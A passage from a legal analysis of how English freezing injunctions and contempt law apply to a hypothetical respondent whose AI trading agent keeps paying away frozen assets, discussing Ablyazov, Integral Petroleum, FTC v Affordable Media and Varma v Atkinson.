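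### Cryptoassets as property

English law traditionally recognised two kinds of personal property. Things in possession are physical objects, and things in action are rights that the owner enforces by suing, such as the right to be paid the balance of a bank account. A bitcoin is neither, because it is not a physical object and nobody owes it to the holder. Under section 1 of the UK Parliament's *Property (Digital Assets etc) Act 2025*, in force since 2 December 2025, something can be property even if it fits neither category. The Act does not list the assets that qualify, so judges still have to decide which ones do.

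There is now little dispute that the main cryptoassets are property. *Yuen v Li*, decided in March 2026, concerned more than 2,300 bitcoin that the claimant said had been stolen. According to Travers Smith's *Third class stamp*, nobody in the case argued that bitcoin could not be property. The judge struck out a claim for conversion, the civil wrong of interfering with someone's goods, but that limits an owner's remedies against a thief and does not affect freezing injunctions. 3PB's *Three Months On* (2026) describes a decision that the stablecoin Tether is also property.

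Courts also freeze these assets in practice. *Wilden v Person Unknown* (Vassall-Adams, 2026) concerned a worldwide freezing order against an unidentified thief who had taken bitcoin worth about €2.5 million. Reed Smith's *English High Court grants freezing and disclosure orders* reports that the judge regarded bitcoin as an asset to which property rights can attach and found that the requirements for a freezing injunction were met. Ms R would be unlikely to persuade a judge that the coins her AI agent trades are not "assets".

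### Assets that the respondent controls but does not own

Paragraph 7 of the model order has optional words that extend the order to assets in which Ms R is interested "legally, beneficially or otherwise". These words cover property that she holds in her own name as a trustee for somebody else. The Ministry of Justice warns in a footnote that applicants should not ask for them as a matter of course and must justify including them.

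The footnote does not apply to the next sentence, a standard part of the order that gives the extended definition of assets. Under that sentence, Ms R's assets include anything that she has power, directly or indirectly, to dispose of or deal with as if it were her own. The leading decision on these words is *JSC BTA Bank v Ablyazov*, in which the other four Supreme Court judges agreed with Lord Clarke (2015).

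Mukhtar Ablyazov had been chairman of a Kazakh bank, which accused him of misappropriating more than US$10 billion. In November 2009 the bank obtained a worldwide freezing order against him for £451,130,000. The order allowed him to spend £10,000 a week on living expenses and a reasonable amount on legal advice. Between September 2009 and December 2010 he entered into four loan agreements, each for £10 million, with two companies in the British Virgin Islands. The agreements let him use the money at his "sole discretion" and direct the lender to pay it to anyone. He drew the full £40 million and directed payments that included more than US$16 million to his former solicitors, about US$500,000 in relation to a London property and about US$390,000 to lawyers for other defendants. The bank did not accept that the lenders were independent of him, but the courts decided the case on the assumption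 that the loans were genuine.

Two lower courts held that he had not dealt with any of his assets. The Court of Appeal had considered, among other things, that judges should be flexible enough to keep up with "sophisticated and wily operators". Lord Clarke held that courts should not apply that flexibility when interpreting an existing order. They must read the order strictly, but they can respond to a new method of avoidance by varying it or making a new one. An applicant who discovers that the order does not cover something an AI agent can do should therefore ask the judge for better wording.

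The bank lost its main argument under that strict approach. Lord Clarke accepted that lawyers would ordinarily class a right to borrow money as an asset. But courts and commentators had long understood that a freezing injunction does not stop a respondent from borrowing. Borrowing increases the respondent's debts without using up anything a successful claimant could seize. Lord Clarke thought it wrong to disturb that understanding in an order backed by penalties.

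The bank won on the extended definition. Ablyazov did not own the lenders' money, but he had power to tell them what to do with it, and by directing them to pay other people he dealt with it as if it were his own. The lenders' right to cancel any undrawn part of the loans made no difference, because they were bound until they used it. His obligation to repay them made no difference either.

### An AI agent that draws on credit

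Suppose Ms R's bank has agreed to an overdraft of £300,000 and her AI agent uses £80,000 of it to pay a supplier. Like Ablyazov's lenders, the bank must pay whoever she chooses until it withdraws the facility, so the payment is probably a dealing with her assets under the extended definition, even though the account contained none of her own money. That conclusion would be harder to reach for credit she can use for only one purpose, such as a loan from a trading platform that she must spend on that platform, because Ablyazov's discretion over the money was central to the Supreme Court's reasoning. Dougherty and colleagues say the answer depends on the type of loan as well as the wording of the order.

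The effect of an unused overdraft on the sum in paragraph 6 is less clear. If it counted in full, Ms R's assets would rise from £1,150,000 to £1,450,000, and she could give away £400,000 of her own money while leaving only £750,000 that a creditor could seize, which would defeat the purpose of the order. It would be better to give the overdraft little or no value, since the order uses market value and nobody would pay much for a right to borrow money that must be repaid. The judge who first heard Ablyazov's case foresaw "intractable questions of valuation" if borrowing rights were assets, and the Supreme Court's judgment did not resolve them. Ms R's safest course is to have the AI agent leave the unused overdraft out of her total but count any payment from it as spending her own money.

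If the AI agent borrows £100,000 and pledges £120,000 of her coins as security, it deals with the coins by charging them. Paragraph 5 then deducts the £100,000 debt from the value of her assets. The total stays the same while she has the borrowed cash, and falls to £1,050,000 when the AI agent spends it.

### Wallets held by a company or trust

Many people trade cryptoassets through a company. If Ms R's company holds the wallet and she is its only shareholder and director, she controls the coins in practice, but company law treats them as the company's property. The courts have struggled to reconcile that rule with the extended definition.

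Twenty Essex's *Lakatamia Shipping v Nobu Su & Ors* reports that two High Court judges gave conflicting judgments on the same day in 2013 on whether a standard freezing order covers the assets of a company that the respondent wholly owns. In one, *Group Seven v Allied Investment*, before Mr Justice Hildyard, the claimant alleged that Paul Sultana had breached a freezing order by settling a US$500,000 debt owed to his company for US$200,000. The Court of Appeal dealt with the conflict in *Lakatamia v Su* in 2014. Inner Temple Library's *Lakatamia Shipping Co Ltd v Su and others* (2014) summarises the decision: the standard order did not freeze the company's assets, but it did freeze the respondent's shares, so he must not make the company dispose of its assets in a way likely to reduce the shares' value.

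*Ablyazov* put that reasoning in doubt a year later, because the Supreme Court based the extended definition on control, not ownership. The High Court considered both decisions in *FM Capital Partners v Marino* in 2018. One defendant, Mr Ohmura, objected to an order that named the assets of three companies he owned. Serle Court's *Freezing Orders* (2018) explains that the judge followed the Supreme Court on what the definition meant but still held that it did not cover the companies' assets. A director who decides what a company will do with its property acts as part of the company, not as an outsider giving it instructions. The judge thought it appropriate to require Mr Ohmura to give notice of dealings with the companies, to protect the value of his shares.

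An exception applies to a company that merely holds the respondent's money. *Freezing Injunctions* (Fitzwilliam, 2019) quotes Hildyard's description of non-trading companies that are "in truth no more than pockets or wallets" of the respondent. According to *English High Court Confirms the Scope of Freezing Injunctions* (Browne and Schurr, 2019), the court in *FM Capital* accepted that an order could cover such a company's assets if the company had no active business and the respondent dealt with the assets outside the ordinary course of business.

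The distinction could decide whether Ms R is in breach. Suppose £300,000 of her £1,150,000 is shares in a company whose only asset is a wallet containing £300,000 of coins. If the AI agent gives away £200,000 of the coins, the shares lose about £200,000 in value and her total falls to £950,000. She has diminished the value of her own asset, whether or not the company is a genuine trading business. If the AI agent instead exchanges £200,000 of the coins for others of equal value, the shares keep their value. There is no breach if the company is a genuine trading business, because the coins were never hers. If the company exists only to hold the wallet, a judge may treat the coins as hers and the exchange as her dealing. If the AI agent pays Ms R's rent and restaurant bills from the company's wallet, that would be good evidence that the company exists only to hold it.

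Whether the order covers trust assets depends on Ms R's role. If she is the trustee and holds coins for her children, the order covers the coins only if the applicant has obtained the optional words about legal and beneficial interests. If somebody else is the trustee, the extended definition applies when the trustee simply does what she says, but not when the trustee is independent, makes the decisions and can refuse her requests.

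### Can an AI agent be the "third party" that holds the asset?

The optional last sentence of paragraph 7 treats Ms R as having power over an asset if a "third party" holds or controls it in accordance with her instructions. Although in ordinary language this describes an AI agent with access to her wallet quite well, an AI agent is not a person in English law, and lawyers normally use "third party" to mean a person who is not one of the parties. Mondaq's *FM Capital v Marino &amp; Ors* quotes an order which adds that a third party "shall include a body corporate". If the drafters thought it worth mentioning companies, which are legal persons, an applicant should not assume that "third party" includes software unless the order says so.

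The applicant rarely needs the AI agent to count as a third party. If Ms R owns the coins, they are her assets whoever or whatever holds the key. If she does not own them but can direct the AI agent to move them for her own purposes, that power brings them within the extended definition, even without a third party. Lord Clarke read the last sentence of that definition as expanding it, not restricting it. Where a wallet provider holds the key and follows the AI agent's instructions on her behalf, the provider is a company and can be the third party.

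The difficult case is a wallet whose key is sealed inside a chip, where Ms R can no longer give instructions. She now has no power over the coins, so the extended definition does not cover them. The AI agent cannot own them either, because it is not a person. Unless she has given them away, the coins she put in are probably still hers. But they may be worth very little under the order, since neither she nor a creditor can reach them. If £200,000 of her £1,150,000 were in such a wallet, a judge might conclude that she had only £950,000 and so had nothing to spare.

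### Working out what Ms R may spend

Unless an exception applies, Ms R may deal only with her free surplus, the £150,000 by which her assets exceed the sum in paragraph 6. The table shows the effect of different transactions, ignoring fees and assuming that no other exception applies. Each row starts from the original £1,150,000.

| Transaction | Amount dealt with | Total left in England | Allowed by paragraph 6? |
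|---|---|---|---|
| Payment of £100,000 | £100,000 | £1,050,000 | Yes |
| Payment of £200,000 | £200,000 | £950,000 | No |
| Two payments of £100,000 | £200,000 | £950,000 | Only the first |
| Exchange of £100,000 for an asset of equal value | £100,000 | £1,150,000 | Yes |
| Exchange of £200,000 for an asset of equal value | £200,000 | £1,150,000 | Probably not |

The last row is the most likely to surprise a respondent. The exchange costs Ms R nothing and leaves the applicant with just as much to enforce against, but she has dealt with £200,000 of her assets, which is £50,000 more than the order allowed. She could argue that a freezing injunction exists to preserve value and that a judge should resolve any doubt in her favour. The wording is against her, because the order forbids dealing with assets as well as diminishing their value. The rule also has a practical basis, since coins that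 she can send anywhere within minutes are less secure for the applicant than a bank deposit of the same value. A judge might still regard such a breach as technical and impose little or no penalty.

An AI agent that trades all day might make ten exchanges of £100,000, which add up to £1,000,000. The natural reading is that the order applies to each dealing separately, at the time it happens. All ten exchanges would then be allowed, because each is smaller than the surplus, which is still £150,000 after each one. If the AI agent had split one large exchange into pieces to keep each below the surplus, the applicant could argue that the pieces were really a single dealing.

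Price changes can also affect which payments are allowed. Suppose £400,000 of Ms R's assets are cryptoassets and they lose 40 per cent of their value overnight. She has not breached the order, because the market caused the fall, but her total is now £990,000 and she has no surplus. Any payment the AI agent makes the next morning, even of £50, needs an exception. A spending cap in the software would not solve this. A limit of £150,000 per payment would allow both of the £100,000 payments in the table, and an AI agent with access to only one of her accounts cannot calculate the total.

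### "The ordinary and proper course of business"

Paragraph 9(2) permits dealings in the ordinary and proper course of business, even if they take Ms R's assets below £1,000,000. This exception has no upper limit, so she may be able to pay a supplier's invoice for £200,000 even if that leaves her with £950,000. Saranovic's *Rethinking the Scope of Freezing Injunctions* lists the exception among the safeguards for defendants, and notes that the Court of Appeal has recognised that a freezing injunction can ruin a thriving business.

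Dougherty and colleagues emphasise that "ordinary" and "proper" are separate requirements, as the Court of Appeal held in *Michael Wilson & Partners v Emmott* (2015). A payment can be honest but unusual for the business, or routine but improper, for example if Ms R regularly overpays a supplier who returns the excess to her privately.

Most supplier payments should qualify. If the AI agent pays the same timber merchant each month for roughly the same quantity at the market price, it makes no difference that software rather than a bookkeeper approved the invoice. The result could change if the AI agent pays £200,000 in advance for a year's timber to get a discount. If Ms R has always paid monthly, that is not how she ordinarily does business, even though it may be a sensible bargain. It also replaces £200,000 in the bank with a promise of future deliveries.

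Automated trading is harder to bring within the exception. Ms R first has to show that her trading is part of a business, and investing spare cash from a furniture workshop may not qualify. Dougherty and colleagues cite a 2018 decision in the *Kolomoisky* litigation for the point that a respondent who manages investments through companies may not be acting in the ordinary course of business. Someone who has traded full time on her own account for years has a better case.

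Even then, the court would have to decide what is ordinary for an AI agent that changes its own strategy. Ms R might argue that varied and unexpected trades are normal for her because she has always given the agent wide discretion. That argument has some force if the agent's past trades really were varied, as it would for a client who had long given a human fund manager the same discretion. But the exception concerns her business, and it would mean very little if every trade counted as ordinary because the software chose it. If the agent has usually bought £5,000 to £20,000 of listed shares at a time, a £200,000 purchase of a new token from a company abroad is probably outside the exception.

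Starting a new business is also outside the ordinary course, although a court can permit it, as the Court of Appeal recognised in an earlier *Ablyazov* decision in 2010. Dougherty and colleagues explain that a court will not give permission if the apparent purpose is to put money beyond the claimant's reach, or if the business has no reasonable prospect of success. Courts will also ordinarily allow a respondent to pay other genuine creditors, because the applicant has no priority over them. In doubtful cases Ms R should ask for a variation before the payment, and she has to persuade the judge to grant it. An AI agent that identifies a promising new venture would have to wait until she had done so.

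Optional words in paragraph 9(2) add a condition to the exception by requiring the respondent to tell the applicant's lawyers before each dealing. The Ministry of Justice regards this requirement as exceptional because of the harm it can do to a business. If Ms R's order included those words, the exception would not cover even a routine invoice that the AI agent paid before anyone had told the lawyers.

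## Must the respondent stop an AI agent that was already running?

The model order sets out what Ms R must not do, but it does not require her to switch anything off. If she reads it and does nothing, her AI agent will keep pursuing the goal she gave it and may pay away frozen money. Whether she is then in contempt depends on how far a prohibition can require someone to act. Under the English cases, she probably does not have to recall a payment she had already ordered, but she takes a serious risk if she lets the AI agent make new ones.

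### Uncleared cheques

Lawyers have faced a version of this problem with cheques. A person who writes a cheque instructs her bank to pay, but the bank does not pay until the recipient deposits the cheque and it clears, which can take days. If a court freezes the account in the meantime, she has already done everything needed for the payment, but she can still countermand the cheque (tell the bank not to pay it).

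Paragraph 8(3) of the model order lets an applicant list the money in the respondent's bank accounts as frozen, and optional words add the amount of any cheque that has not cleared. In footnote 9, the Ministry of Justice advises including those words only where appropriate, because they "might be construed as requiring the Respondent to take steps to stop payment". The footnote makes an exception for payments that the order permits anyway.

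Ms R could rely on this footnote. Even the optional words only raise the possibility that she must stop a cheque, so an order without them presumably imposes no such duty. The model order has no optional words about payments that software is about to make, so she has even less reason to think that she must stop those.

The applicant can argue that paragraph 8 only gives examples of what paragraph 6 already freezes and adds no duties, because it lists assets that the prohibition includes "in particular". On that reading, letting a named cheque clear can break the order only if it counts as disposing of the money under paragraph 6, which covers the money in Ms R's account whether or not paragraph 8 mentions it. The footnotes are also guidance and not part of the order, and this one raises a doubt without resolving it.

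The rest of the model order favours Ms R. Where it requires her to do something, such as disclose her assets, it does so expressly and sets a time limit. Paragraph 17 makes it a contempt for anyone notified of the order to "permit" a breach, but paragraph 6 does not forbid the respondent to permit a transfer. The applicant cannot use paragraph 17 to supply that prohibition, because paragraph 17 applies only where there is a breach to permit.

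Both sides could make the same arguments about a standing order, which tells a bank to pay a fixed sum at regular intervals, or a direct debit, which lets the recipient collect the money. The customer gives her authority once, the bank acts on it later, and she can cancel it in between. Many of these payments are for rent or household bills, so the exception for living expenses may cover them.

With cheques, the customer's duty to stop payment is usually less important because the bank can refuse to pay. In *Z Ltd v A-Z and AA-LL* (1982), the Court of Appeal held that an innocent third party must do all it can to comply with a freezing injunction, and that the order permits a bank to break its contractual obligation to honour the customer's cheques. An AI agent that signs transfers with a private key needs no bank, so Ms R may be the only person who can stop it.

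### Cargo already on its way

In *Integral Petroleum SA v Petrogat FZE & Anor*, Foxton (2020) had to decide what an injunction required of people who had given instructions before the court made it. The injunction concerned a cargo of fuel oil rather than frozen assets. Integral had bought the oil for delivery by rail from a refinery in Turkmenistan. In January 2018 the sellers, who were in dispute with Integral about payment, asked the railway to send more than 70 of the tank cars to Iran instead. On the evening of Saturday 13 January, a judge ordered the sellers to take "no steps whatsoever" to direct the cargo there, and to sign a letter by noon the next day stating that it must not go to Iran. They did not sign in time, and on 27 January 37 tank cars crossed the border. Integral asked the court to imprison Mahdieh Sanchouli and her father, who ran the selling companies.

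Integral argued that the sellers were sending the oil to Iran for as long as the railway carried it on their instructions, so the prohibition required them to stop the shipment. Foxton rejected that argument. Obeying a prohibition does not generally cost the respondent anything, whereas an order to act requires positive steps, and courts grant it much less readily. He read the prohibition strictly and held that the sellers did not have to interrupt a shipment they had already consigned, however easily they could have done so.

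He also quoted *Re Jones*, a 2013 case in which a court had ordered a mother to hand over her children at Cardiff railway station by 4pm on a particular day. The judge said that a court cannot read implied terms into an order when someone's liberty is at stake, and cannot imprison a person for failing to act unless the order sets a deadline. An implied duty to stop an AI agent would face both objections, because the order neither mentions the duty nor gives Ms R a deadline for carrying it out.

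The Sanchoulis were nevertheless in contempt, because the sellers took new steps after the injunction. On 18 January their representative in Turkmenistan, Ms Lobis, wrote to the customs authority asking it to amend the declaration so that the oil could go to Iran. Customs made the change a week later because of her letter. Foxton accepted that Ms Sanchouli did not see the letter until February, but he was sure that she had told Ms Lobis, in effect, that it was "business as usual" for those tank cars. He added that, unless told to stop, Ms Lobis would obviously keep doing whatever was needed to ship them.

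Some of the AI agent's payments are like the oil on the railway. If Ms R chose the recipient, the amount and the date before the order, and the software merely submits the payment on that date, only mechanical steps remain. If the AI agent instead reads the market on Friday, picks an investment and signs a transfer, it is taking new steps to carry out a general instruction, as Ms Lobis did when she wrote to customs. On the view that an AI agent is a tool, that transfer is Ms R's own act and happens after service. The applicant then need not show that Ms R had a duty to countermand anything, because the complaint is that she disposed of the money on Friday.

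Ms R can point out that Ms Lobis was a person acting for the sellers, and that Ms Sanchouli spoke to her after the injunction. Ms R may have given her software no instruction since the order, so a judge could treat her silence as mere inaction. The two orders are also worded differently. The *Integral* injunction prohibited taking steps, while the model order forbids disposing of assets "in any way", which more naturally covers a disposal that needs no fresh step from the respondent. The applicant probably has the better argument if the AI agent was still deciding what to pay after the order, but *Integral* makes that argument difficult if nothing remained to be decided.

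### A director's duty to take reasonable steps

English law already expects some people to intervene when they know of an injunction. In *Attorney-General for Tuvalu v Philatelic Distribution Corporation Ltd* (1990), Lord Justice Woolf said that a director who knows the company is under a court order not to do something must take reasonable steps to ensure that it obeys. If the director wilfully fails to take those steps and the company breaks the order, the court can punish the director. Mondaq's *Holding the Director in Contempt* describes a case in which Mr Justice Eder applied the same duty to a director whose company was subject to a freezing order. Mondaq's *Contempt of Court* reports a High Court decision confirming that courts can still commit directors and officers for breaches of orders made against their companies.

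If Ms R traded through a company and the order froze the company's assets, this duty would apply to her as a director. She could not let the company's AI agent make forbidden payments and then argue in her defence that she had done nothing. As Foxton explains, a failure to act is wilful unless the director can reasonably believe that another director or officer is dealing with the matter. An AI agent is neither, so Ms R could not meet that test by assuming that the software would detect the order and stop.

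But the order in Ms R's case is against her personally, and the *Tuvalu* rule does not fit an individual exactly. Under that rule, a court finds that the company has broken the order and then asks whether the director was responsible. Ms R's case involves no company, and the order does not bind the AI agent, so the agent cannot commit a breach that she has failed to prevent. The applicant would have to ask the court to extend the rule by analogy.

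There is a good reason to extend the duty to individuals. A director is liable for their own culpable conduct, and a person who knowingly leaves software to empty a frozen account may be just as culpable. It would also be strange if Ms R had to intervene to protect a company's frozen money but could let her software spend her own frozen money. The counter-argument is that the company cases impose the duty because a company can obey an order only if the people who run it make it do so, whereas an individual can obey a prohibition by not doing what it forbids.

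The duty also goes no further than the order. Foxton set out the *Tuvalu* rule in *Integral* but held that Ms Sanchouli did not have to recall the oil, because the injunction did not require the sellers to recall it. Even if the rule applies to individuals, it probably does not oblige Ms R to cancel a fixed payment that she ordered before service, but it would matter for payments that the AI agent has yet to choose.

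Reasonable steps for those payments would depend on what Ms R can control. She could pause the software, withdraw its access to her accounts or tell her bank about the order. She doesn't have to stop payments that the order allows, and if the software lets her, she could limit it to paying regular suppliers. A sudden stop may be expensive if the AI agent is halfway through a trade. Ms R can ask the applicant's lawyers to agree in writing to an orderly sale, or ask the court to vary the order. If the order turns out to have been wrong, the applicant's promise to compensate her may cover the loss. These costs are one reason a court might hesitate to find a duty that the order doesn't state, but they don't justify letting the AI agent begin new trades.

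### From Monday to Friday

Suppose that on Monday Ms R tells her AI agent to move spare cash into overseas investments during the week, and leaves it to choose the investments, amounts and times. She knows of no claim against her. At noon on Tuesday, the applicant's lawyers serve the order on her in person. At 1pm the AI agent sends £200,000 abroad, which reduces her assets in England from £1,150,000 to £950,000. On Friday it sends another £50,000. No exception covers either transfer, and she can pause the AI agent from her phone throughout.

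| Time | What Ms R knows | What she can do | Case for contempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | Nothing of the order | Change or cancel the instruction, but has no reason to | None |
| Tuesday, noon | That she has been served, and the terms once she reads them | Pause the AI agent and take advice | None yet |
| Tuesday, 1pm | Depends on how much she has read and understood | Pause the AI agent, if she realises that it may pay | Weak, unless she chose to let it run |
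| Friday | The terms of the order and that the AI agent is still running | Pause it, restrict it or seek a variation | Strong, though open to argument about inaction |

On Monday there is no order for Ms R to break. There was also no injunction when the *Integral* sellers first redirected the oil, and Foxton looked for something they had done after it was granted.

Whether the respondent answers for the 1pm transfer depends on what happened during that hour. Foxton's findings about the two Sanchoulis and the letter show how closely a judge may look at timing. The injunction reached Ms Sanchouli by email at 3.54am her time, with a deadline of 11am for signing the letter. She had read a draft the night before, and Foxton was sure that she read the order early enough to sign. Her father did not speak English and relied on her to translate. Foxton could not be sure that her father had known of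 the order in time, so he did not find him in contempt for missing the deadline.

Ms R had no draft the night before. If she spent the hour reading the order and trying to reach a solicitor, the applicant would struggle to prove beyond reasonable doubt that she was responsible for the transfer in any way that deserves punishment. The applicant's case would be much stronger if the AI agent had notified her at 12.15 that it was about to send £200,000 and she had decided to let it. She could not excuse that decision by saying she wanted to check first whether the order was valid. Foxton said someone who deliberately misses a deadline to investigate is still in contempt, although the reason may affect the penalty.

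By Friday Ms R has had three days. She knows that the AI agent is still running and that she told it to send cash abroad that week. Albion Chambers' *Contempt of Court* quotes the Court of Appeal in *Varma v Atkinson* (2020), which held that a person can be in contempt without realising that they are breaking the order, provided they know of the order and know that they are "doing or omitting to do certain things". So it would not help Ms R to say she thought an order about what she must not do did not cover leaving software running. *Varma* does not settle whether leaving it running is a breach, because an omission is a contempt only if the order required the omitted act.

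The applicant's case on Friday would be almost unanswerable if Ms R had helped the AI agent since Tuesday, for example by adding money to its account, renewing its access or telling it to carry on. Each is a positive act after service, and *Integral* shows that a court will treat "business as usual" as an instruction. The case would be weakest if Ms R had scheduled the £50,000 payment herself on Monday, to a named recipient, because that is hard to distinguish from the consigned oil or an uncleared cheque.

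### When Ms R cannot stop the AI agent

Now suppose the AI agent's key is sealed inside a chip and Ms R cannot pause the agent. If the order only prohibits positive acts, she need not plead inability, because she has done nothing since being served. Inability matters if a court treats each new transfer as her own act, or if the judge has expressly ordered her to stop the AI agent or bring the assets back.

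*Integral* does not set a general English rule on inability to comply. Foxton lists a principle that an order must be possible to comply with, but this means only that the time for compliance must still lie ahead. His treatment of the first letter is more helpful to Ms R, because he asked whether Mr Sanchouli had had a meaningful opportunity to respond before the deadline. A respondent who raises a positive defence must produce some evidence for it, and the applicant must then prove the contempt beyond reasonable doubt. If the evidence supports a reasonable innocent inference, the application fails.

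However, judges scrutinise respondents' claims that they could not comply. On 26 January a second judge ordered the *Integral* sellers to sign an amended letter "forthwith". Ms Sanchouli signed it on 29 January, after most of the oil had gone. She said she had been at her sister's wedding in Iran with a poor telephone and internet connection. Foxton accepted that she was at the wedding but found that she could have asked another director to sign. She had been in regular contact with her father by telephone and WhatsApp, and her solicitors had reached her.

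A judge would look for similar ways round a sealed key. Ms R cannot sign transfers herself because the key is sealed, but she may control the AI agent in other ways. In the arrangement Hu and Fangting describe, the person who deploys an AI agent sets its objective, holds separate "owner keys" and collects the profits. If Ms R could change the AI agent's objective on Tuesday, she could tell it to stop trading. If she pays for the server it runs on, she could stop paying.

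The technology may also help Ms R prove that she has no control over the agent. Allen and colleagues explain that a trusted computer can issue a certificate showing that a particular program produced a particular result. An expert could then examine that program for a pause command or an owner's override. The certificate would not show whether she had some other influence, such as an arrangement with the person who runs the server.

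### The Andersons' trust

The American case *FTC v Affordable Media* shows what can happen when a respondent's own arrangements leave them unable to comply with a court order. Denyse and Michael Anderson sold investments by telephone in what turned out to be a Ponzi scheme, in which money from later investors pays the returns promised to earlier ones. Their company may have raised at least $13 million and kept an estimated $6.3 million in commissions. The couple had put their profits into a trust in the Cook Islands. In April 1998 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, obtained an order freezing their assets and requiring them to bring their foreign assets back to the United States.

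The Andersons and a Cook Islands company were the trustees. Under the trust's terms, a court order interfering with the assets could count as an "event of duress", which would automatically remove any trustee in the country where it occurred. The Andersons faxed the company an instruction to return the money. The company refused to do so, replying that the order was an event of duress, and removed them as trustees. The Andersons told the court that they could no longer comply. The trial judge found them in contempt and had them taken into custody in June 1998. He released them that December but found them still in contempt.

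Writing for the federal appeals court in *FTC v. Affordable Media, LLC*, Wiggins (1999) upheld the contempt finding. He accepted that inability to comply is a defence to civil contempt, but said the person who pleads it must show "categorically and in detail" why they cannot comply. The burden would be especially high for people who use a trust of this kind, he said, because their attempts to obey may be a charade.

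The Andersons failed because they still had control. They were also the trust's "protectors", which let them appoint new trustees and certify conclusively that no event of duress had occurred. They had earlier obtained more than $1 million from the trust to pay their taxes. When the FTC told the court that they were the protectors, they immediately tried to resign, which Wiggins took as a sign that they knew what powers the position gave them. Because they could comply, he did not decide whether people who deliberately make themselves unable to comply have a defence, though he doubted that they do.

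*Integral* is consistent with much of this. Foxton also considered whether people had been able to comply, and he tested Ms Sanchouli's excuse against what she could have done. In the American case, the FTC had to prove the breach only by clear and convincing evidence, and the Andersons then had to prove that they could not comply. An English applicant, by contrast, has to prove contempt to the criminal standard, even after the respondent has produced evidence of inability. An English court can also punish a past breach, so it may still matter that Ms R could have stopped the AI agent on Tuesday, even if she can no longer do so by the hearing.

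Unlike Ms R, the Andersons were also under an order that expressly required them to bring the assets back, so doing nothing was plainly a breach unless they had an excuse. The model freezing injunction contains no such requirement. *Affordable Media* is therefore most useful to an English applicant who has obtained an express order about the AI agent.

### Innocent arrangements and deliberate ones

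The English authorities are less clear about a respondent who made it impossible for herself to comply. It seems sensible to ask when she did it and why. If Ms R sealed the key two years before the dispute, to protect her coins from hackers, she neither disobeyed a court nor tried to. Punishing her for the transfer would mean punishing a choice that was lawful and harmless when she made it.

If she moved coins into a sealed wallet after service, by contrast, her later inability to stop the agent would hardly matter. The transfer would itself be a dealing with her assets, and it would probably also diminish their value. She would be in contempt for the transfer even if the AI agent never paid anyone, unless the free surplus or an exception covered it.

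The case between these two is difficult. Ms R seals the key because she expects to lose a claim and wants to keep the money from the claimant. The Andersons created their trust in July 1995, nearly two years before they joined the scheme, but the court still regarded it as a device for frustrating American judges, so an early date does not prove an innocent purpose. An English applicant could argue that Ms R should not benefit from an inability to comply that she created deliberately. She would answer that she could not have disobeyed an order that did not yet exist, whatever her motive.

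The same problem is sharpest if Ms R arranges in advance for service of an order to trigger a transfer. The event-of-duress clause worked similarly, because the court's order set off the change that the Andersons then relied on as an excuse. If Ms R can cancel the transfer after service and chooses not to, the case against her is stronger than it is for an ordinary Friday transfer. She knows what will happen and intended it, so it is hard to describe her silence as mere inaction.

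If Ms R cannot cancel the transfer, the applicant would argue that she disposes of the money when it leaves her account, using a device she built to move it in response to a freezing order. Ms R would argue that she did nothing after the order bound her. *Integral* gives her some support, because Foxton did not treat the sellers' earlier instructions as a breach. But those sellers had redirected the oil because of a commercial dispute, not arranged for it to move when a judge prohibited it. On the tool analysis, the triggered transfer is Ms R's own disposal, and a court could accept that without implying any duty to act.

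The applicant could also rely on the other form of contempt, interference with the administration of justice, which does not depend on the wording of the injunction. The applicant would probably have to prove that Ms R meant to obstruct the court. A device that operates only when a court order arrives would be unusually good evidence of that intention, although intention would be harder to prove if she set it up years before anyone threatened a claim.

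## Is it a defence that the AI agent acted on its own?

English law has no specific defence that an AI agent acted on its own. A respondent who blames her agent must either raise a doubt about something the applicant has to prove or show that the breach was an accident. She cannot shift liability for contempt to the software, because it has no legal personality. An individual who took real precautions against a payment has a fair chance of avoiding a finding of contempt. That chance is poor if the agent achieved the result she asked for by a route she did not foresee. A company probably has less room to argue than an individual.

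### What the applicant must prove

Kingsley Napley (2020), a law firm, takes the usual test from *Masri v Consolidated Contractors*, a 2011 High Court decision. The respondent must have known the terms of the order, acted or failed to act in a way that breached it, and known the facts that made this conduct a breach. The applicant need not show that the respondent meant to disobey.

Some courts ask for even less. In *Secretary of State for Transport v Cuciurean* (2021), a trespass case, the Court of Appeal held that an applicant need not prove actual knowledge of the order. Mondaq's *Trespass* reports that correct service and at least one deliberate act that in fact breached the order were enough. The applicant's lawyers served Ms R in person and she has read the order, so the dispute in her case is about the deliberate act and what she knew about the payment.

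Rose (2020) gives the fullest recent explanation of why intention does not matter, in *Varma v Atkinson & Mummery*. Sanjiv Varma controlled a company that collected about £7.6 million from investors to turn a derelict hotel in Bristol into student flats, but never bought the hotel. Its liquidators obtained a worldwide freezing order against Mr Varma and a company he owned in the United Arab Emirates. The order required each of them to swear an affidavit about their assets. Mr Varma did not swear one for the UAE company, and said he had not realised he had to. A later order gave him until 4pm on 11 July 2019 to send a letter telling that company's bank to disclose its statements. He did not provide it until 26 July, because he had asked for permission to appeal and thought he could wait for the answer.

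The trial judge accepted that Mr Varma had not intended to breach the order about the letter, but still found him in contempt on both points. The Court of Appeal agreed. Mr Varma knew about the orders, and he knew that he had neither sworn the affidavit nor sent the letter. His misunderstanding of what the law required could affect only his sentence.

Rose traced the rule back to *Stancomb v Trowbridge UDC* (1910), where Mr Justice Warrington held that someone who does what an injunction forbids cannot defend themselves by saying there was "no direct intention to disobey". She also rejected the Court of Appeal's contrary decision in *Irtelli v Squatriti*. In that case, the owners of a property mortgaged it despite an injunction against dealing with it, but the court did not find them in contempt because they had not breached the order intentionally. The judges had not heard about the earlier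 cases, and one decision they did hear about was later overturned.

In *Heatons Transport v TGWU* (1973), Lord Wilberforce gave the reasons for the rule. The party who obtained the order is entitled to have it enforced, and the administration of justice normally requires some penalty for disobedience that is "more than casual or accidental and unintentional". Ms R's best argument relies on those last words, which suggest that some breaches are too accidental to punish, though Lord Wilberforce was explaining a policy and did not define an accident.

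### How much must Ms R know about the payment?

Mr Varma's case does not decide Ms R's, because his mistake was about the law and hers is about the facts. He knew that he had not sent the letter, but she does not know that her AI agent is paying £200,000 to a company abroad.

Much depends on how broadly the judge describes what Ms R was doing. The applicant would say that Ms R knew she was using software to spend her money, with nothing to stop it from taking her below £1,000,000. Ms R would say that the breach was one particular payment, and that she didn't know it was happening or how large it was.

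Her description fits the wording of the *Masri* test better. The payment is a breach because it is larger than her free surplus and outside the exceptions. She did not know there was such a payment. But if that were always an answer, a respondent could avoid contempt by setting up the software and never looking at her account. As in *Quoine*, a judge could avoid that result by treating a deliberate decision not to look as equivalent to knowledge.

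The case is harder if Ms R's only reason for not looking was that she trusted the software. Employers are often in a similar position, since an employee can break an injunction without the employer's knowledge.

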